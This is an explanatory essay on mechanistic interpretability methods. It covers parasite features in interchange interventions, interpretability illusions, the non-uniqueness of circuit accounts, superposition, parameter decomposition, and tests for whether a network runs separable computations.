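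Rotations are safer because they can't amplify anything. If we rotate the axes for d and s by 45 degrees and swap along their sum, moving from 27 + 64 towards 18 + 11 only lowers s to −1.05, and the answer stays 91. But if d were about 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the same rotation would work. A second theorem in the paper covers such cases, provided that m is larger than the largest s plus t and the inputs within each group are close together.

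### Gender and verbs, carries and tens

The researchers then looked for parasite features in trained language models. Each map they used was a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

In the first experiment, the researchers tried to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model. They learned the map from 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. Swapping the learned variable made the singular or plural verb required by the invented rule much more likely, and had a stronger effect than the rotations. The model doesn't follow this rule on ordinary sentences. For pairs with the same gender, the researchers trained the map to leave the verb unchanged, so the experiment shows that the variable can control the verb, not that the model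 matches a full algorithm.

To see what the map had done, they moved sentences to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. The sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, while the output switched between singular and plural along the other. When they did the same for real subject-verb agreement, the singular sentences already lay where the output was singular, and the plural sentences where it was plural.

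In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation did slightly better than the best of the more flexible maps, multiplying the odds of the intended kind of verb by about 13 compared with about 12. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds by about 8 and the best of the more flexible maps by about 17. *Parasite Features* suggests that the rotations may have found parasite features in GPT-2 Medium, but doesn't test this.

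The second experiment is more worrying because it tested a plausible variable, whereas no researcher would seriously propose that gender controls number. The MIB benchmark includes the carry in two-digit addition as a variable that researchers might hope to find in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of the problems. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but the slightly more flexible map seemed to succeed, and swaps in layer 20 changed the tens digit as predicted.

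The researchers give three reasons for thinking that this was a parasite feature too. First, the plane of the two coordinates had the same crossed pattern as in the gender experiment. Second, removing both coordinates from the layer's activations only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model clearly didn't need them to add. They mattered slightly more than random dimensions, since removing two of those left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13 on average. Third, the same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%, even though no sensible method of addition would add 7, for example, when there is a carry.

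I think the last result is the most convincing of the three. The paper acknowledges that networks can compensate for a removed part, so a small loss in the removal test doesn't prove that the part was idle. Making the carry add 7 avoids this problem because it doesn't remove anything. It shows that changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence for a carry variable, since the method works just as easily with rules that the model can't be using. The model could still have a carry variable, perhaps one it stores nonlinearly.

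### When are two directions independent?

A parasite feature is only a mistake if the two directions really are unrelated in the network. *Parasite Features* admits that this is hard to define, and offers two conditions that it considers sufficient in general but not necessary:

- Independence in the data: the two directions concern things that are conceptually distinct and causally unrelated in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, so a competent model should handle them separately.
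- Independence in the subspace: the two directions don't interact in the network's computation, so moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

The first condition is about the world more than the network. Models pick up accidental correlations, so a poorly trained model might link two unrelated things. The carry also fails this condition, because carries and tens digits are closely related. The argument against the carry variable must therefore be based on what happens inside the model.

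The second condition is closer to separate evolution. In the numerical example, changing d has no effect on how far someone must push s. But the paper notes that this condition isn't necessary either, because two directions might interact while another mechanism offsets the effect in normal operation.

### An earlier dispute about illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a similar problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. Their simplest case is a network that takes a number x and calculates

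h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,
y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output y always equals x, and the signal passes through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ never changes, so h₂ is dormant.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected. A swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes it to 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the swap adds 2 to each. The three neurons are then 3, 2 and 1, and y is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has used the difference in the disconnected neuron, h₁, to change the dormant neuron, h₂, which affects the output.

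Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small when it performed indirect object identification, the task of naming the recipient. They used distributed alignment search to learn a direction in a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's log-odds in favor of the right name by 46.7% on average. When they first removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the log-odds fell by only 13.5%. Swapping the whole block slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

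They also found a direction that passed these checks in the residual stream, the running total to which each block of the model adds its output. Swapping along this direction flipped the model's answer 74.8% of the time, and 63.1% of the time after they removed the part that the most relevant later components ignore. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which those components were most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for two random directions.

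Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The suspicious direction in GPT-2 flipped the answer only 4.2% of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a small effect can still matter because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with this effect would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a related experiment on factual recall that trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because such training can produce a direction that just returns the source's answer.

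Their main objection is that a direction isn't faulty just because part of it has no effect through the later weights. Activations normally vary in many such ways, and a good description of a variable may include some of this variation. To show this, they apply the removal test to h₃ in the small network. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃ along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the neuron that carries the signal.

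This calculation assumes that the remaining part isn't rescaled to length 1, although Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1. With rescaling, h₃ gives 5 and passes, but the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because the part of it that affects the output also points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. The test doesn't favor h₃ in this network in either case, so the objection still holds.

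The two sides agree that the small network has no privileged axes. If we rotate the axes for h₁ and h₂ by 45 degrees, the output becomes the sum of three contributions, x − x + x, two of which cancel. On this description, the halfway direction carries a real copy of x. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but not for GPT-2, where they think the division into blocks is meaningful. They expect directions like theirs in every block between two communicating components, and find it implausible that all these blocks contain strong signals that happen to cancel.

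The reply works less well against parasite features. Wu and colleagues can say that h₁ and h₃ are both parts of one distributed representation of x, but gender isn't part of a representation of the verb's number. The discriminative direction of a parasite feature may also be used elsewhere in the model, and the steering direction may be active in normal runs. Looking for disconnected and dormant parts therefore won't always reveal the link. *Parasite Features* therefore treats the earlier illusions as a special case. It seems better to test whether information on the input side reaches the output side when nobody intervenes.

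### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Even if none of the variables are parasitic, a test may fail to single out one account of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every possibility. Their first example is an XOR network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

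One study used two strategies to explain a neural network. The first was to look for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and then try to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. This yielded 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all. The second was to start from two candidate algorithms and look for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' inner variables under interchange interventions. This yielded 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

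Méloux and colleagues call two accounts incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behavior at the same level of detail but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, most of the accounts were incompatible with one another.

One of their other XOR networks shows where some of the readings come from. In one of its circuits, two neurons in the second hidden layer, P and Q, feed the output:

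| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We can read the output neuron as "not P" or as "Q and not P". These readings differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. The simple mapping account leaves the same kind of ambiguity. Setting both neurons to 0 by hand could settle which reading is right.

Relabelling accounts for some of the others. For this network, the researchers also tested 56 formulas for XOR under interchange interventions, and only four of them fitted. Two of the four are

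not (A and B), and (A or B);
not ((A and B) or not (A or B)).

The second formula is the first with 0 and 1 swapped on both inner variables, and it fits the same neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair. The four formulas therefore describe only two algorithms, each under two labellings. Méloux and colleagues excluded swapped labels when they counted readings of circuits, so relabelling can't explain the 45,543 readings.

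When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Longer training didn't solve the problem.

### Training one network on several gates

Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six gates in parallel. The gates shared two inputs, but each had its own output neuron. The average number of accounts per gate fell as they added gates, up to four, after which the changes were no longer statistically significant. They had expected a fall because a network computing more gates should use its neurons more efficiently and rely on a smaller part of itself for each one.

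This result is a good reason not to treat the number of valid accounts as the number of computations. A network that only has to compute XOR doesn't seem to compute it hundreds of times more than a network that also computes AND and two other gates. The count seems to depend largely on the number of spare neurons. The XOR-only network has more of them, so there are more ways to include or leave out parts that make no difference.

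The gates in these networks aren't independent computations either, however well each is separated from the rest. Changing the inputs to one gate changes the inputs to all the others, so the gates don't meet the condition of separate inputs. To study independence, we would need to train networks on gates that each have their own pair of inputs.

It isn't clear how far the exact numbers apply to language models, but the general problem seems to occur in them too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, searches using different input examples find circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its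 answer was low and less common when it was high.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an account of a network needs to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets us control it. Accepting several equally good accounts is reasonable when the goal is control, but it doesn't tell us how many computations the network runs. Choosing the simplest account doesn't tell us either, because many accounts tie or differ by a single neuron. The researchers think stricter criteria may help, such as requiring an account to cover all of the network's states and to justify every part it leaves out.

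### Evidence for more than one computation

To find out whether two valid accounts describe two computations, we have to list the variables of both together and check them for independence. The accounts "Not P" and "Q and not P" fail because they are two interpretations of one output neuron. Two circuits that share most of their neurons will usually fail as well. If two circuits pass, we have some reason to think the network runs the same computation twice, like two processors in lockstep.

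Removing one circuit and checking whether the other still works is useful but can mislead. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* notes that some language models have backup components that take over only when the main ones are disabled. A second circuit that works after the first is removed may therefore have been idle before, so we also need to check its activity in an undamaged run. The result can also depend on the method of removal. In one of the paper's studies, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

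Overlap between circuits for different tasks is also hard to interpret. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components use largely the same blocks across tasks, while circuits made of single neurons vary between examples of the same task. Two tasks that use the same blocks may still be independent, since one block can hold separate variables in different directions, just as one grid holds both the row and the column of the lit cell.

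Before relying on any of these tests, we should check that each variable is more than a parasite feature. We can try to link the same input direction to an absurd output, as the researchers did when they made a carry add 7. We can also trace which earlier components write to the variable and which later ones read it. Tracing would immediately reveal the false carry in the network that adds two-digit numbers, because no later layer reads d, and s hardly changes from one problem to the next.

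## Networks that do run separable computations, and how this is shown

Researchers have trained some networks to run several computations at once. We can study these networks to see what separation looks like when we already know it should be there.

### Several images at once

*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that take up to five images at a time and give a separate answer for each. They are ordinary networks with only the first and last layers changed, which adds 0.03% to the number of parameters. The images in each training input were picked at random without regard to one another, so the second image carries no information about the first, and training removes its influence on the first answer.

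The researchers wanted to get several predictions using about as much computation as one. After training, they gave the network three copies of the same image and averaged its three answers. This raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.0% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in a hundred categories. Averaging helps only if the answers contain different mistakes, and these answers differed as much as those of separately trained networks. When the researchers used a network with one image as input and three outputs, the three answers were almost identical.

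To find out whether the subnetworks used different neurons, they measured how much each neuron responds to each image. For a neuron with activation a(x₁, x₂), the influence of the first image is

V₁ = the average over x₂ of [the variance of a(x₁, x₂) as x₁ varies],

and V₂ is the same with the images exchanged. Almost every neuron had a clearly positive value for one image and a value near zero for the other. These networks come very close to meeting the whole definition of independence. Any image can accompany any other, hardly any neuron depends on both, and each image is a separate input. When all the images are the same, the subnetworks resemble processors in lockstep, except that each has its own weights and so runs a different program for the same task.

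In *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures* (2022), Sun, Ramé and colleagues measured the overlap that remained in a later design with two subnetworks. For each feature, they took the strength of its connection to each of the two classifiers at the end of the network and divided the smaller value by the larger. The overlap was 4.9% in a small network and 8.2% in a larger one. Connection strengths only indicate what a classifier could use, so they don't measure how often a change in one image changes the answer about the other.

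Splitting a network into separate subnetworks leaves many of its connections unused. If two subnetworks each take half of the neurons in every layer, each has only a quarter of the connections between layers, and the other half of the connections must have weights close to zero. With four subnetworks, each has a sixteenth. Havasi and colleagues found that a standard network for ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, didn't have enough capacity for two separate subnetworks. It did better when they used the same image for both inputs in 60% of the training examples, which let the subnetworks share features.

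Sun and colleagues also restricted each classifier to the parts of the final layer that came from its own image. With suitable starting weights, the subnetworks' overlap rose to over 99%, and the accuracy of each subnetwork in the small network rose from 71.6% to 79.0%. Averaging the two answers then gave no improvement, because the subnetworks had become identical. A network can still do two separate runs with shared weights, just as one program can process two files, but both runs use the same program.

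### Several images in the same neurons

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, let every image use the same neurons. Their networks combine each input x with its own key a, a long list of random numbers, and add up the results:

s = a₁ ⊙ x₁ + a₂ ⊙ x₂,

where ⊙ is the operation that combines an input with a key. Long random lists are nearly at right angles to each other, so undoing the first key gives x₁ plus a little noise. The network processes s as a whole and separates the answers at the end.

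If the processing were linear, the two inputs would not interact at all, because the response to a sum would be the sum of the responses. *Infrastructure-Native Computing with Electric Power Grids* (2026) uses this property to process two images at once in a simulated power grid, with voltages as inputs and currents as outputs. Neural networks are not linear, so Menet and colleagues trained the layers to roughly preserve lengths and angles, which keeps the inputs apart. They trained a separate network for each number of images:

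| Images at once | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 78.4% |

Accuracy is only an indirect measure of interference. The power grid was less accurate with two images than with one, even though its response was linear, because each image had fewer places to enter. One image might also shift the network's confidence about another without changing its answer. The measure that Havasi and colleagues used would not help here, since each neuron presumably responds to every image. A better test would hold one image fixed, change the other, and check whether the answer about the first changes.

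Some designs fail to keep the inputs apart. A transformer's attention layers compare words with one another and reduce each comparison to a single number. If several inputs share the layer, that number mixes them. DataMUX, an earlier system, had this problem. With two inputs, it scored 20% and 6% on two tasks that require looking up something earlier in a sequence. Menet and colleagues changed the attention layers to keep the comparisons separate, and scored 97% and 99%. *RevMUX* (2024) combines inputs for a pretrained language model, using reversible layers so that the answers can be separated again.

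### Parallel procedures in arithmetic

Small networks trained on modular addition also develop several procedures, without being trained to. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so with twelve numbers, 8 + 6 = 2. Such a network represents each number as a point on a circle, and usually has several circles with different frequencies. If there are n numbers, the number a is at the angle ka on the circle with frequency f, where k = 2πf/n.

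Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, distinguish two ways of using a circle. In the "clock" procedure, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the angle k(a + b). In the "pizza" procedure, it averages the two points, which gives a point at half that angle, and a later layer doubles the angle. Each possible answer c then gets a score:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c)),
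pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)).

The correct answer gets the highest score from either formula, but with only one circle, a wrong answer often scores almost as high. With 59 numbers and a frequency of 1, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the next number 0.994. A circle with a frequency of 15 gives the next number −0.03, but it gives 0.994 to a number four steps away. Adding the two circles' scores separates the correct answer, at 2, from both the next number, at 0.97, and the number four steps away, at 1.90.

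The pizza procedure also works poorly when two points are on opposite sides of a circle, because their average is close to the center. If a and b are 29 apart, the first factor is only 0.03 on the circle with frequency 1, but 0.39 on the circle with frequency 15. One circle can therefore compensate where another is weak, which may be why Zhong and colleagues often found several imperfect copies of the procedure in one network.

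According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), earlier studies all reported a separate circuit for each frequency. If the circuits are separate, changing the angle in one doesn't change the others, so the conditions of free setting and separate evolution hold. The condition of separate inputs fails, because every circuit receives the same a and b. The logic gates that Méloux and colleagues trained in parallel also shared their inputs. The frequency circuits normally carry the same information too, because 59 is prime and the exact angle on any one circle therefore identifies the sum. They work in parallel on one problem, and the output layer adds their scores.

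Clock and pizza networks may have more in common than their formulas suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us recover a number from 0 to 5 from its remainders after division by 2 and by 3. No exact split of this kind exists for 59 numbers, so each group of neurons responds to roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth number. Whether the two networks run different algorithms therefore depends on how much detail we include, though the number of frequency circuits in each network is the same at any level of detail.

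*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes a similar split in a one-layer transformer that does ordinary addition. The transformer computes each digit of the answer in an "independent" stream, with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. But the streams don't have separate inputs. The tens digit of 27 + 64, for example, depends on whether 7 + 4 produces a carry, so the tens stream has to use the units digits too.

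*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the language model Claude adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One path works with approximate values, such as "about 40 plus about 60", and arrives at roughly 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together the two results give 95. A review of the paper compares the last-digit path to a memorised multiplication table.

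These two paths seem closer to independence than the modular circuits. Neither result determines the other, since a sum near 92 can end in any digit. Changing 36 to 46 changes the approximate sum but not the last digit, while changing 36 to 37 changes the last digit and moves the approximate sum only slightly. The paths therefore have almost separate inputs, though both start from the same two numbers. The model combines their results into a single answer, so to check whether one path affects the other, we have to look inside the model before that point.

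### More circuits than neurons

A network can also run separate circuits in overlapping sets of neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend in that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

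| Features present | Activations | Measurements | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| second | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present, but each is halved when two are. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is present and might be mistaken for another, from simultaneous interference, where both are present. If two independent features are each present in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000. Superposition therefore works best for rare features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes this rarity as central to the idea.

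A rotation can separate two numbers that share two neurons, so overlap alone doesn't make features interfere. The features in the table interfere because two neurons can't hold three numbers that can each be set freely. Circuits in superposition can at best be nearly independent, and only for inputs that activate few of them at once.

Networks that run separable computations on shared neurons can be very efficient. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes the AND of every pair of m features, with a small error, using roughly m^(2/3) neurons. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and m^(2/3) is 100, although the layer needs more neurons than this because the formula leaves out some slowly growing factors. The AND of features 1 and 2 and the AND of features 3 and 4 have separate inputs, so they can be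 almost independent even if they use the same neurons. In a deep network, small errors could build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them.

Interference can also run mostly in one direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a neuron that stores two features at different strengths, so that one interferes heavily with the other but receives little interference in return. A second neuron suppresses the weaker feature when the interference would do the most harm.

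### Splitting the weights

If circuits can overlap in their neurons, we may do better to look for them in the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method that treats all of a network's weights as one long list and writes it as a sum of lists of the same length, called components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

A network's weights can be split into components in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for components that meet three requirements. They must add up to the original weights, only a few of them should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each should be simple, which roughly means that it reads from and writes to few directions.

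In the example with three features, the weights that produce the activations form a table with two rows and three columns, one for each feature. Each component keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. When only the first feature is present, the other two columns multiply zeros, so we can delete them without changing the output. Standard ways of factoring such a table find at most two parts, because it has only two rows.

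Braun and colleagues tested the method on networks of this kind, with 5 features in 2 neurons and 40 features in 10 neurons. The components it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but their magnitudes were about 11% and 7% too small.

They then trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each with its own input and output. The method found a component for each function. When they deleted a random half of the components, the output changed little if the components for the active inputs remained, but the error was large if those components were deleted. Some components also computed part of a second function, and this happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers. Because every function has its own input, this network is a better example of independent computations than the arithmetic networks,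 even though the functions share neurons.

The first method was too slow for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further version to a whole language model. It works as follows:

1. Write each matrix of weights as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write one direction, plus a leftover that makes the sum exact.
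2. Train a second network to predict how important each part is on each input, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each part by a random number between its importance and 1, run the model, and compare its output with the original. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, while a part with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear.
4. Do the same with numbers that a search has chosen to make the output as bad as possible.
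5. Adjust the parts and the predicted importances to reduce both errors, with penalties for high importance, frequent use and a large leftover.

Steps 3 and 4 rule out a trick much like Putnam's. Someone could invent a separate part for every input, designed to give the right output on that input and marked as unimportant on all others. Every output would be correct, but we would learn nothing from the parts about how the model works. The trick fails because the method must be able to leave in any combination of unimportant parts, and the invented parts would then interfere with one another.

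The penalty for frequent use favors splitting parts that do two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some parts served two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along the part's reading direction and the other when they pointed the opposite way. If such a part is fully important at 500 of 1,000 positions in a text, its penalty is 0.5 × log₂ 501, or about 4.48. Splitting it into two parts that are each fully important at 250 positions lowers the total penalty to about 3.99.

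The model has 67 million parameters, and the method found about 10,000 parts in use, of which about 205 mattered at any one position. When the researchers kept only the important parts, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. They also changed one part's output to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. This was an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

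The biggest weakness is in step 4. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, but after 320 steps it differed by 40.2, so some sets of supposedly unimportant parts can severely distort the output. Some of this is expected because idle circuits in superposition each add a little noise. The noise normally averages out, but a search can delete every circuit whose noise is negative and keep the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to demand.

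Random or worst-case deletions can still show that a seemingly complete circuit is incomplete. For a prompt ending in an unclosed angle bracket, a 14-part circuit predicted the closing bracket correctly when the researchers deleted everything else, but failed completely under worst-case deletions. *Interpreting language model parameters*, a post about the work, says this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other means.

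The method also relies on different computations being in use at different times. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Interpreting language model parameters* concedes that it would have trouble separating circuits in one layer that are all active at every position of every text. The subnetworks of Havasi and colleagues are also always active together, so the clearest example of independent computations may be difficult for this method. Grouping the parts into larger mechanisms raises the same problem. In Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, grouping parts that are important at the same time recovered the known mechanisms of a toy network, while a measure based on the parts' effects on the output, which Mayner had expected to work better, did not. But grouping parts this way could merge two independent computations that are always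 active together, like the clock and the thermostat in an oven.

### A two-by-two test

A more direct way to check a claim of two computations is to intervene on each one and measure the effect on both. This gives four numbers. Suppose that we have three networks that add two-digit numbers, and that in each we have found one group of activations for the units column and another for the tens. The networks follow different rules:

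- The separable network adds each column and ignores carries, so 27 + 64 gives 81.
- The one-way network carries from the units to the tens, as we normally do, so 27 + 64 gives 91.
- The entangled network also carries from the tens back to the units, so 57 + 64 gives 22. (The ordinary sum is 121, and the network adds the leading 1 to the last digit.)

We make interchange interventions on one group at a time, using pairs of problems that differ in both columns, since otherwise we might miss a group that secretly carries information about the other column. The following numbers are invented:

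| Network | Group we replace | Units digit changes | Tens digit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | units | 97% | 2% |
| | tens | 1% | 98% |
| One-way | units | 97% | 51% |
| | tens | 1% | 98% |
| Entangled | units | 96% | 52% |
| | tens | 49% | 97% |

We also need a control, such as random changes of the same size to other activations. If these change either digit in 2% of runs, the 1% and 2% in the table are not evidence of dependence. The 51% clearly is evidence of dependence, and we should expect about that figure because roughly half of the swaps change whether there is a carry. The one-way network is a cascade, like the box with two lamps.

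The high numbers matter as much as the low ones, because if we had picked two groups of activations that the network never uses, all four numbers would be close to zero and the groups would look independent. We should also check that each digit changes to the predicted value. Finally, we should look at the network's confidence as well as its answers, since a small but consistent shift may never change a digit.

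The table mainly tests separate evolution. To test free setting, we have to start from every combination of the two groups' states, or a good sample of them. To test separate inputs, we change the digits in the problem instead of the activations. The frequency circuits for modular addition could pass the test that changes activations but would fail the one that changes digits, because changing the numbers that one circuit receives changes them for all the others. The circuits also contribute to a single answer, so we would have to measure the effects on each one before the output layer adds up the scores.

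*KPFlow* (2025) uses a related table for networks that learn several tasks at once. It compares the changes in a network's activity that come from a task's own errors with those that come from another task's errors. This measures interference during learning. Two computations might interfere during learning even if they no longer affect each other after training.

### What the test misses

Backup components can hide a dependence by compensating for a deleted part. Parts can also cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, deleting either one changes the output but deleting both does not, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important. It therefore helps to add a third row to the table, in which we intervene on both computations at once. In the separable network, both digits should then take the values from the other problem. In the bracket example, neither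 single deletion shows how much the prediction depends on the pair of parts. Deleting one part lowered the probability of the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.158, deleting the other lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046.

One group of neurons can also affect another late or indirectly. In a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each step, the influence may pass only through a third group. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) reports that the direct weights of such networks did not reveal how they had divided up a task, while the total influence over many steps did. We should therefore let the network run for many steps before we measure one group's effect on another.

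The test also doesn't show whether we chose the right groups. A flexible alignment map can produce the predicted changes by itself, and a parasite feature can make an unrelated direction look like part of a computation.

The hardest problem is that two computations may interact only on inputs we never try. With the three features in two neurons, testing one feature at a time would find no interference, although any two features together halve each other's readings. If two computations interact on one input in 1,000, a test with 500 random inputs has a 61% chance of missing the interaction. Searching for the worst case finds rare interactions sooner, but as the language model's results show, it also finds combinations of harmless noise that would almost never occur in practice.
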